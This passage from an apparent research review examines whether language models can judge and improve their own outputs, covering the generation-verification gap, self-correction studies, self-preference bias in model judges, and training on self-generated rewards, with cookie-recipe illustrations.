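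The reply works well for familiar food. If thousands of people have baked nearly the same cookie, a model can predict the next batch from what they wrote. Even then, writing loses detail. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) uses the data-processing inequality to argue that a model given only a description of some data can't recover what the description left out. A review that calls a cookie "a bit dry" doesn't record how dry it was or how long it had been out of the oven. Giving the model the original measurements would fix that, but there are none for a cookie that no one has baked.

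More detailed records of old food also wouldn't always show how people will react to new food. Zenil and colleagues point out that different explanations can fit the same observations but predict different results when something is changed. Suppose every miso cookie with reviews also contained browned butter, and the reviews were excellent. People may have liked the miso, or they may have liked the butter and put up with the miso. Both explanations fit every review, so even a model with access to all of them can't determine which is right. The explanations predict different reactions to a miso cookie made with plain butter, so to find out which is correct, someone has to bake one and ask people to taste it.

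Until then, a model's guess can still help decide which cookies to bake first. Food Manufacture's *AI can't replace human flavourists* (2026), a trade-press opinion piece, accepts that models that predict how people will receive a product ("virtual consumers") may have some value for early screening, but not as a replacement for real tasting.

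## Whether judging is easier than producing

A model that ranks its own recipes can save someone a lot of baking, but only if the higher-ranked recipes are better. People usually expect them to be because they think judging is easier than producing. Pang and colleagues compared judging and writing scores, but these scores couldn't be used to determine whether judging is easier. A better test is to have the model discard the outputs it rates poorly and check whether the rest are better on average.

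### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Let f be the model that writes the outputs and J(f) their average true quality. The judge g gives each output a score û_g, and a rule w turns that score into a weight. The simplest rule keeps only the outputs that score above a threshold. J(f[w(û_g)]) is the average quality after weighting. When f and g are the same model, the gap between J(f[w(û_g)]) and J(f) measures what self-assessment adds.

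Suppose a model writes ten cookie recipes, four of which would make good cookies. It then judges them, passing 80% of the good recipes and 50% of the bad ones. On average, 3.2 good recipes and 3 bad ones pass, so the share of good recipes rises from 40% to 3.2 ÷ 6.2, or about 52%. The gap is this change in share, about 12 percentage points. If the model passed good and bad recipes at the same rate, the share would stay at 40% and the gap would be zero, however strict or lenient the model was. If it passed bad recipes at a higher rate than good ones, the gap would be negative, and picking at random from all ten recipes would work better than picking from those that passed.

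The judge in this example gives the right verdict on 6.2 recipes out of ten, only slightly better than the six it would get right by rejecting everything. But a judge that rejected everything would never find a good recipe, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether a judge is useful. The example also shows that self-assessment can help even if judging is no easier than producing, as long as the model is more likely to accept a good output than a bad one.

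A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point from filtering. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the largest possible gain and averages the results across prompts. In the cookie example, the model gained about 12 of a possible 60 points, a relative gap of about 19%.

Filtering also helps only when the outputs differ in quality. If a model writes ten nearly identical recipes, even a perfect judge can't find a better one among them.

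### Mathematics, trivia and Sudoku

Song and colleagues measured the gap in open models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used models that had only been pretrained, because later training can already include some self-improvement. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of the gaps are mainly of historical interest.

Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged them in three ways. In the first, the researchers took the probability the model gave to "Correct" over "Incorrect". In the second, the model wrote a short justification followed by a score or a verdict. In the third, it compared answers in pairs in a knockout tournament. The table gives results for the Qwen-2 family on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For these results, the models justified their scores and the researchers kept answers that scored 8 or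 more out of 10.

| Model size (parameters) | Correct answers before filtering | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

The relative gap grew with pretraining compute, and Song and colleagues found the same trend in other families when models justified their scores. The plain gap showed no clear trend. To see why, they had models judge each other's answers. The gap grew with the strength of the judge and shrank with the strength of the writer, because a stronger writer's remaining mistakes were harder to detect. When a model judges its own answers, the writer and the judge improve together, so the two effects partly cancel.

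The smallest models often gained nothing. Results also depended heavily on how the models judged their answers. Qwen-1.5 with 14 billion parameters gained 1.7 points when it justified its scores, but lost 5.6 points when the researchers kept the 20% of its answers with the highest probability of "Correct". Keeping only the answers that passed several kinds of check usually worked better than any single check. A poor result with one prompt therefore doesn't prove that a model can't judge its own work.

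On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, no model gained as much as one point, and some got worse. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of the questions correctly and gained at most 0.3 points. Song and colleagues suggest that answering a trivia question depends only on whether the model has learned the fact, so looking at its answer again doesn't help if it hasn't.

Song and colleagues tested models on small Sudoku puzzles with four rows and four columns, where a solution is correct if every row, column and two-by-two block contains the numbers 1 to 4. Most models gained nothing from filtering their own solutions, even though checking a solution is far easier than solving the puzzle. The main exception was Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters, whose share of correct solutions rose from about 9% to 26%. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters went from about 2% to 7%, but the Llama 3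 model of the same size got slightly worse. A task that is easy to check in principle can therefore still be too hard for a particular model to check. Song and colleagues think the models had probably seen people mark maths answers in their training text, but not check Sudoku grids.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar threshold in newer models. Small models often changed correct solutions into wrong ones when revising. A model with 4 billion parameters improved itself on logic puzzles with two or three characters, each of whom always lies or always tells the truth, but its feedback wasn't good enough to extend this to puzzles with six to eight characters. The paper also cites studies in which models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters improved themselves, so the threshold may depend on the task and the model family.

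### Recognising facts before recalling them

Davidson and colleagues found a much larger difference on facts. They invented 150, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, so that no model could have learned them before. They then trained models from four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2) on sentences that stated each fact in ten ways. As training went on, they asked each model to name the cure, and separately asked whether Hoibalbali was the cure. They also offered false answers, so that a model couldn't do well by always agreeing.

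The models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. For part of training, a model could judge answers well above chance while almost never giving the right answer. With more training the difference mostly disappeared, although it persisted in the smallest Phi-4 model.

Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point.

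Another experiment replaced the answer to each fact in all the training sentences. The models then gave the new answer, but when asked to judge, they accepted both the new answer and the old one. None of the training sentences stated that the old answer was now wrong. Similarly, if cookbooks changed the recommended temperature for a type of cookie, a model might use the new temperature in its own recipes and still approve a recipe that used the old one.

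Davidson and colleagues then looked for these patterns in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3. They couldn't control what those models had trained on, so they chose facts that attract different amounts of coverage: values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor reliably judge facts with very little coverage, but could do both for facts with a lot of it. When coverage was moderate, they were better at judging facts than producing them. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but when shown a score it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones.

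The models also had some trouble with facts that change. They were more likely to accept the wrong song for a given position in the American singles chart if that song had held the position a week earlier or later. More reasoning didn't reliably help with judging. When the researchers raised the reasoning setting of GPT 5.4 mini, it accepted 91% of true statements across the three main sets of facts, up from 71%, but it also accepted 57% of false ones, up from 46%.

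### Why the results on facts differ

Unlike Song and colleagues, Davidson and colleagues subtract the share of questions that a model answers correctly from the share of its verdicts that are right. Guessing inflates this difference, just as it did in Pang and colleagues' test. The smallest GPT 5.4 model answered essentially no questions correctly, partly because it often declined to try, and 39% of its verdicts were right. Its gap is therefore 39 points, compared with 28 for the full-sized GPT 5.4. But the small model accepted 71% of false statements and only 49% of true ones, so filtering by its verdicts would lower the share of statements that are true. Davidson and colleagues also define a version of the judging score that subtracts what guessing would achieve, but they don't use it to compare model sizes.

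Davidson and colleagues also made up the false answers, for example by changing a basketball score by up to ten points. A model that filters its own answers instead has to reject mistakes that were probable enough for it to write. If GPT 5.4 judged its own basketball scores as well as it judged the researchers' versions, filtering would raise its accuracy on the 2013 games from 50% to about 87%. If it accepted its own wrong scores as readily as its right ones, filtering would not raise its accuracy. Davidson and colleagues did not test such filtering.

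Another possible explanation for the near-zero gaps on Natural Questions is that the models had seen those facts often enough to both produce and recognise them. This can't fully explain the result, because even the largest Qwen-2 model got most of the questions wrong. But the questions may have mostly covered facts that a model had either learned thoroughly or hardly seen, and neither kind would produce a gap. Song and colleagues also reported only one way of judging trivia, the probability of "Correct", which had been less reliable than written justifications in mathematics.

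Finally, the measure in *Mind the Gap* compares answers to the same question. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model's confident answers were more often correct on tasks that included trivia. Some of that success may have come from telling easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help a model choose among several answers to one question. For example, a model that can predict that its cookie recipes will be better than its soufflé recipes may still be unable to pick the best of ten recipes for the same cookie.

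### Producing without understanding

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) argues that models can produce work they don't understand. A person who can write an expert summary of an article can nearly always recognise a good summary. But models are trained directly to reproduce expert work, so West and colleagues expected them to become good at producing it without understanding it equally well.

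"The Generative AI Paradox" compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 sets of language tasks, such as continuing a conversation or summarising a news article. In one version of each task they wrote an answer, and in another they chose one from several options. On ten of the 13 sets, at least one of the models did better than people at producing answers but worse at choosing them. GPT-4 picked the correct news summary every time when the wrong options were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

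West and colleagues also asked the models about their own writing. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years sketching designs for a house. When asked about the story, it answered that they had sketched only one design. A model that misreads its own story could easily miss a contradiction in the plot.

These results don't rule out a positive generation-verification gap, because West and colleagues compared models with people. A model could choose better than it writes and still choose worse than a person. In their image tests, the systems that matched pictures to descriptions were more accurate than the picture generator but less accurate than people. Those systems were separate from the generator, so these tests provide little evidence about self-assessment.

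*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh et al., 2024) reports a later test on 905 trivia questions. GPT-4 answered 88% of the questions correctly but graded only 80% of other models' answers correctly. Google's PaLM-2 did better at grading, with 70% correct, than at answering, with 66%. GPT-4 also failed to mark about 8% of its own correct answers as correct.

The models often accepted correct answers to questions that they had got wrong themselves. PaLM-2 did so 89% of the time and GPT-4 78%. Oh and colleagues take this as a sign that the marks don't reflect the models' knowledge, but the models could also have recognised answers they couldn't recall. Leniency is the more likely explanation for PaLM-2, which, by the paper's counts, accepted 84% of wrong answers even to questions it had answered correctly. GPT-4 accepted only about 20% of such answers, so it may have recognised some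 facts it couldn't recall, though its 78% comes from just 45 cases.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, studied tasks closer to creative writing. They asked models for examples and non-examples of 32 concepts, including literary ones such as slant rhyme, where the sounds match only partly. In a separate query, they asked the same model whether its answer was a true example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, did so less than 2% of the time.

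The newer model's consistency is encouraging, but it doesn't show that its judgement could improve its work. A model that approved every rhyme it wrote would never contradict itself, and its gap would be zero. Self-assessment is useful only if it catches the model's mistakes. In another test by Mancoridis and colleagues, models marked answers they had written to be either right or slightly wrong, and o3-mini gave an unexpected mark about a third of the time.

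### What carries over to taste

Some evidence suggests that models, like readers, can recognise good work they couldn't produce. Davidson and colleagues cite earlier research in which models preferred stronger models' answers to their own. But it is a different task for a model to choose the best of its own drafts, because they are likely to be much closer in quality.

Calculating the gap also requires a true quality for each output. In mathematics an answer key provides this, but for cookies it has to come from people, who disagree. Suppose four of a model's ten recipes make crisp cookies and six make chewy ones, and the model passes 80% of the crisp recipes and 50% of the chewy ones. Among the recipes that pass, the share of good ones rises from 40% to 52% for people who like only crisp cookies and falls from 60% to 48% for people who like only chewy ones. The gap is about plus 12 points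 for the first group and minus 12 for the second, so a gap in matters of taste means little until someone specifies whose taste it refers to.

Researchers can at least compare a model's judgments of writing with those of a particular group of readers. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 14 models chose between pieces of writing and agreed with human preferences 53.9% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. If a model did equally well with pairs of its own drafts, it would pick the one readers prefer only slightly more often than a coin toss would.

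A model can also prefer different stories as a judge from those it tends to write. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compares models before and after post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Post-training made the models' stories more predictable, but when the models judged which of two stories was better, their preference for the more predictable one rose by less than one percentage point. A judge could therefore favour an unusual draft that the same model would now rarely write. But when asked which story was more creative, every post-trained model failed a basic competence check that the original models had passed. And if more predictable stories are also more alike, the judge has less variety to choose from.

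A model can't taste the cookies its recipe would make, so judging the recipe takes much the same knowledge as writing it, including how the dough will behave and which flavours people like together. Rating a recipe is therefore more like answering a trivia question than checking a Sudoku grid. The model might still recognise that a flavour combination tends to disappoint people even though it used that combination in the recipe, much as GPT 5.4 could recognise basketball scores it couldn't reliably recall.

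## Whether a model misses its own mistakes

Filtering helps only if the judge rejects bad outputs more often than good ones. Some of a model's mistakes come from falsehoods it learned in training, and it will probably rely on the same falsehoods when it judges its own outputs.

Suppose a model writes 100 cookie recipes, and 40 of them have a flaw that would spoil the cookies. When it judges them, it passes 90% of the good recipes and rejects 70% of the flawed ones. But if a recipe is flawed because the model is wrong about how far the dough spreads, the model doesn't detect the flaw and passes the recipe as often as a good one.

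| Flaws the judge can't recognise | Good recipes passed | Flawed recipes passed | Share of passed recipes that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 54 | 12 | 82% |
| 30 of 40 | 54 | 30 | 64% |
| 40 of 40 | 54 | 36 | 60% |

The share of good recipes was 60% before any judging, so the judge in the last row doesn't improve it. A weaker judge with different gaps in its knowledge can be more useful than the author. If another model caught only 40% of flawed recipes, regardless of the cause of the flaw, it would raise the share to 69%, compared with the author's 64% in the middle row.

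The judge's approval doesn't show which row applies. As *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, two models that agree may both be right or both be wrong. The paper pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "the dough will spread" and "the dough won't spread", so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. But a model that accepts only the false claim would pass this test.

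### The dispute over self-correction

Researchers have mostly studied this problem through self-correction, in which a model criticises its answer and then revises it. In 2023, Madaan and colleagues reported that models improved their answers with Self-Refine, a method that repeats these two steps. Jie Huang and colleagues soon reported that models often failed to improve their reasoning without external feedback. *AhaPro* (2026), which summarises the dispute, notes that models sometimes replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

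Kamoi and colleagues explained in their 2024 survey why earlier tests had overstated success. Some experiments used the correct answers to guide revision, so the model revised only wrong answers and couldn't spoil right ones, but nobody has that information in practice. Other experiments began with needlessly weak first drafts, such as those from a poor prompt, which left easy improvements for the second attempt. Many also didn't compare self-correction with strong alternatives, such as voting among several answers.

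The survey found no reliable evidence that prompting alone could get a model to correct itself on general tasks. The weak step was the model's production of feedback on its own answers. Self-correction worked with reliable external feedback, after large-scale training for the purpose, or on unusually suitable tasks, such as those where the model can check each part of an answer separately.

Results for newer models are partly different. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested five models on several tasks, including logic formulas and multiple-choice reasoning questions. Solving a formula means setting each variable to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A solution can be very hard to find but is easy to check. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

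| Model | Formulas, first answer | Formulas, revised | Reasoning, first answer | Reasoning, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 27.8 | 26.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 35.0 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 39.0 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 | 42.0 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 | 100 | 84.0 | 85.1 |

All five models improved on the formulas, and none changed more than about 2% of its answers from right to wrong. On the reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. In Codenames, a word-association game with no single right move, the model changed its clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse.

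Prompted models can therefore now correct themselves, at least where they can check an answer against the question. Two language models rated the subtasks of the reasoning test for how easily an answer could be verified, and the gains were larger on the more verifiable ones. Subtasks that scored low for both verifiability and reasoning showed little or no gain. One of these was film recommendation, the closest of these tasks to a matter of taste. The experiment didn't compare revision with sampling more answers, so some of the gains may come from having a second try.

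Gemini 3 Pro gained only about one of a possible 16 points on the reasoning questions. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, so they may already have caught the mistakes they can recognise. If so, a separate request to revise would add little.

Sometimes a model has the knowledge to correct a mistake but doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed the same errors either in a model's own output or in text from outside. Models often corrected the error in the outside text but not in their own output, and the average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5%. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that this average covers fourteen open models and that adding the word "Wait" reduced the rate by 89.3%. Reasoning models often write such words unprompted, so the result may apply less to them.

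Small models can also fail to explain their mistakes usefully, even when they are given the correct answer. *More Yap Less Meaning* gave small models their own wrong reasoning and the correct answer, and asked them to write hints that would help them solve the problem without including the answer. When the models tried again with their hints, accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 percentage points. Small reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones.

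Even a vague request to revise can help a more capable system. In one test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a system's answers met 84% of the constraints in its instructions at first, 87% after a bare request to revise, and 90% after an exact list of the failures.

### Mistakes that users catch

If a model misses some of its own mistakes, a user's complaint could be valuable, but a model judge might not recognise any resulting improvement. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested both possibilities in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*.

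They took 500 difficult requests, mostly about code, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then planted errors in the answers while changing as little as possible. It did this in four ways:

- It swapped a cause and its effect, so that raising interest rates forced up inflation instead of the reverse.
- It removed a crucial detail, such as the condition that limits a database command to deleting inactive users.
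- It replaced a name with a related one, such as one programming library with another.
- It reversed a piece of logic, so that an installation went ahead only if the user was not an administrator.

This produced 2,000 corrupted answers. People checked 64 of them and confirmed that 92% were now wrong. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote short, casual complaints, like those a user might type, with instructions for fixing each error.

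Gemini 3 Flash itself and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then revised the corrupted answers, once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the planted error. It had the intended fix to check against, so this was much easier than finding the error unaided.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 complaints from real conversations between people and chatbots. In both experiments, they selected the cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the revision made without it did not. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro both revisions, this time without the complaint, and asked which was better. The last column of the table shows how often it chose the revision that fixed the problem.

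| Errors | Model revising | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the repaired answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The paper's breakdown by type of error gives slightly different repair rates for Qwen3-8B on planted errors, 49.2% without feedback and 80.8% with it. By either set of figures, feedback helped the smaller model much more. The larger one fixed most planted errors without feedback, so it had far fewer left to fix.

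The judge did worst on the larger model's revisions. In 39% of cases with planted errors, it preferred the answer that was still wrong, and in another 6% it called a tie. In 63% of cases with real complaints, it preferred the unrepaired answer. A developer who relied on this judge could conclude that user feedback makes answers worse.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that a model judges poorly on the errors it struggles to repair. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B, one made with feedback and one without, where only the one with feedback had fixed the planted error. Gemini 3 Flash chose the repaired answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the same error unaided, but only 72.2% when it had needed feedback. Its failures in judging therefore overlapped with its failures in repair, though far from completely. The 72.2% is still well above chance,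 so a model can recognise some repairs that it couldn't make, as the generation-verification gap would suggest.

The claim in the paper's title that models "can not detect" the signal is too strong. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the original answers with corrupted ones that differed only in the planted error, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time for every type of error. Those comparisons included both easy and hard errors. The revisions, however, also differed in many other ways, and those made without feedback had relatively more changes to style. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that polish distracts the judge from substance.

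They also speculate that user feedback contains information that isn't in the model's weights. That is probably true of some complaints, but a complaint that said only that the answer was wrong still raised the repair rate by about 3 percentage points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller. Such a complaint contains nothing about the subject, so the models must already have had the knowledge to make those repairs.

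The results for real conversations are much less certain than those for planted errors. People checked a sample of the model's verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the problem. Their agreement with the model was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some answers labeled as repaired in the real conversations may therefore not have been repaired, and the figures of 34% and 54% depend on those labels. The annotators also couldn't rule out that a revision had introduced new faults, which would sometimes justify the judge's choice. Gemini 3 Flash planted the errors and was also the larger reviser, so its repair rate might differ for errors from another source.

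The study mostly leaves out matters of taste. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed real complaints that reflected one user's wishes, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. They also tried planting errors in creative writing, but annotators found that about 41% of the changes hadn't made the answer invalid, so they left this category out of the main results.

### Whether models favour their own work

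Missing particular mistakes is different from overrating one's work in general. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 models to estimate their accuracy in various academic subjects. Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its accuracy by an average of 25 percentage points, while GPT-5.5 underestimated its own by 6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered about 93% of the questions correctly, but its estimates were 68 points too low on average.

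Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs by others. How often a judge picks its own answer is a poor measure of this tendency, because the best model in a group should often pick its own.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with this by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. The main measure was

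rank bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own author

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, that model's bias is +2. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places, and Qwen3.8-27B had the smallest, at 0.32.

Other measures gave quite different impressions. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors', but this is weaker evidence of favouritism than it looks, because the whole group of judges also ranked its answers highest on average. Its rank bias was 0.97. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher, because it gave low scores to every model's answers.

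A popular explanation is that judges prefer familiar text, meaning text to which they assign a high probability, and a model's own writing tends to be familiar to it. Ansari and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the bias was present when the answers were anonymous and shrank slightly when the judges were told which model wrote each one. But the study compared each model's judgments of its own answers only with other models' judgments. Physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so the models may sometimes have been right about their own answers and the other judges wrong.

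The main reply is that much apparent self-preference is either deserved or the result of poor judgement. Earlier studies tried to remove the deserved part by looking only at cases where the judge's own answer was worse than its competitor's. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this isn't enough, because a model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, and would then often vote for its own wrong answer by chance.

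They therefore added a control, replacing the judge's bad answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model. If the judge votes for that answer just as readily, it isn't favouring itself. On multiple-choice exam questions, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters gave its own wrong answers 43% of its vote on average, only about one percentage point more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters gave its own wrong answers 65%, 23 points more than it gave other models'. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control.

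The models in this test are old, and larger ones tended to show more real bias. The control is also less reliable for open-ended tasks, where other models decided which answer was better. Still, the result suggests that when a judge fails to reject its own bad work, it would often have accepted the same kind of mistake from anyone.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test. Ten recent models each chose sets of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rated all the sets from 1 to 7. Seven models gave their own sets higher average scores. The advantage was 0.003 points after the researchers accounted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two models whose ratings mostly fell on two adjacent scores.

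The researchers then labelled sets as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. The first label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the second, whether or not it was true. In a second test, on research proposals, the same labels raised overall scores but lowered scores for feasibility.

These findings suggest two problems. A model acting as a judge may favour its own style even when the author isn't named, and it may change its score because it is told that the work is its own. A developer can avoid the second problem by presenting the work, such as a cookie recipe, without saying who wrote it. That won't remove the first problem, because the recipe is still in the model's own words.

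### Whether a different judge helps

A judge that wrote none of the answers may still favour those from a related model. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of older open models, using judges that never saw their own outputs. Answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family as the model that wrote them than from other judges. Using human verdicts to account for the quality of the answers didn't reduce the effect.

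Familiarity again seemed to matter. Judges gave each token a typical probability of about 0.5 in text from their own family, compared with 0.25 in text from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the measured family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference, and some of the effect remained. The judges also changed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

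Choosing a judge from a different model family should reduce favouritism, but the judge may still make the same mistakes as the model it is judging. Kim and colleagues found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, but also between more accurate models. Two accurate models from different companies could therefore share more errors than you would expect from their separate origins.

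Changing the type of judge may not solve this either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of automated judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and the correlation remained with more advanced versions. The errors were disagreements with human raters, so unclear marking conventions may explain some of them.

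Adding more judges evens out their individual quirks but leaves the biases they share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of how wordy a response was correlated with its length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Averaging the models' ratings would give a steadier score, but that score would still depend on length far more than people's ratings do.

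A more capable judge can help. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study, Qwen3-8B chose the repaired answer 67.6% of the time when judging its own revisions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it about 81% of the time when judging the same revisions. But when Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, both chose the repaired answer about 54% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the two models were too close in ability for the stronger one to have much of an advantage. Developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to use as a judge.

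## What happens when a model trains on its own judgements

Developers can train a model on its own judgements even if they have no stronger model to act as a judge. The model writes several answers to each prompt and scores them, training makes the high-scoring answers more likely, and the updated model repeats the process. Pang and colleagues' training method worked this way, with a frozen copy of the model doing the scoring. Many later methods replace these scores with an intrinsic reward, a training signal that developers compute from the model's confidence or from agreement among its answers.

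A wrong judgement does more damage when a model trains on it than when the model only uses it to choose among its outputs. A model that overrates cakey cookies will pick the wrong recipe from ten it has written, but the next ten will be no worse. If it trains on that judgement, it will later write more recipes for cakey cookies.

### Two intrinsic rewards

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, a method that rewards a model for being confident. It uses self-certainty, which measures how far the model's token probabilities are from a state of complete indecision, where every token is equally likely:

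C = −(1/(n·V)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V · pᵢ(j))

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, V is the vocabulary size, and pᵢ(j) is the probability the model gives token j at position i. If there were only two possible tokens, a 50–50 split would score 0, a 90–10 split about 0.5 and a 99–1 split about 1.6. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right. Intuitor samples seven answers to each problem and makes those with above-average self-certainty more likely.

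Another common reward comes from a vote. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer y earns

r(y) = 1 if y matches the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question five times, and each answer has an independent chance p of being right. The chance that at least three of the five are right is

P = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

Majority voting raises accuracy to about 68% for a model that is right 60% of the time, but lowers it to about 32% for a model that is right 40% of the time.

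Training on the vote strengthens whichever answer the model already favoured. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how much. (RLVR is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and "unsupervised" means without an answer key.) If the majority answer makes up a share m of the model's answers, a round of training that ran to completion would change that share to

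m′ = km / (km + 1 − m)

where k is greater than 1 and depends on how strongly the training penalises changes to the model. With k = 2, a share of 60% would rise to 75%, then 86%, then 92%. Real updates go only part of the way. But He and colleagues prove that the share still approaches 100%, provided that every update raises it and the majority answer never changes. A model that starts out right 60% of the time on a question therefore ends up always right, and one that starts out right 40% of the time ends up always wrong.

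On an exam with 100 yes-or-no questions, a model might have a 60% chance of being right on each of 70 questions and a 40% chance on each of the other 30. Its average score would be 54. After enough training on its own votes, it would get the 70 right and the 30 wrong, so its score would rise to 70 even though it had learned no new facts. If the proportions were reversed, its score would fall from 46 to 30.

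### The theory of sharpening

Sharpening is training that makes a model more likely to give the answers it already favoured. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of sharpening to explain how a model could improve without new information. The theory starts from the fact that a model can easily calculate how probable a complete answer is, but producing the most probable one may be very hard.

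Suppose a model uses butter in 60% of its cookie recipes and oil in 40%. The most common butter recipe makes up 40% of the butter recipes, or 24% of all recipes. The most common oil recipe makes up 90% of the oil recipes, or 36% of all recipes. A system that always picks the most likely next word will choose butter and never produce that oil recipe, even though it is the model's most likely recipe overall. Sampling many recipes and comparing their probabilities would find it.

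Huang and colleagues prove that a model can learn to almost always give the answer to which it originally assigned the highest probability. For each prompt, the model samples many answers and trains on the most probable one. This works with enough prompts and samples, and the number of samples needed depends on how often the original model already gave that answer. If it did so once in 5,000 attempts, training takes roughly 100 times as many samples as if it did so once in 50. Huang and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs about this many samples, though methods that deliberately explore unusual answers can sometimes use fewer.

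The proofs assume that the model is flexible enough to represent the result of training. They don't show that the model's most probable answer is a good one. Huang and colleagues call the link between probability and quality a tacit assumption and support it with experiments on six tasks and seven models, where choosing the most probable of 50 answers often beat choosing the most likely token at each step. The assumption is plausible for school maths but doubtful for cookie recipes, since the most likely recipe may be an ordinary one.

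*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a training loop in which each new model scores answers by its own probabilities. An error that the first model gives a high probability will therefore score well in later rounds, unless something else in the training lowers that probability.

### Early gains

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 7,500 competition maths problems. The table compares Intuitor with training on the true answers and with training on the model's own votes.

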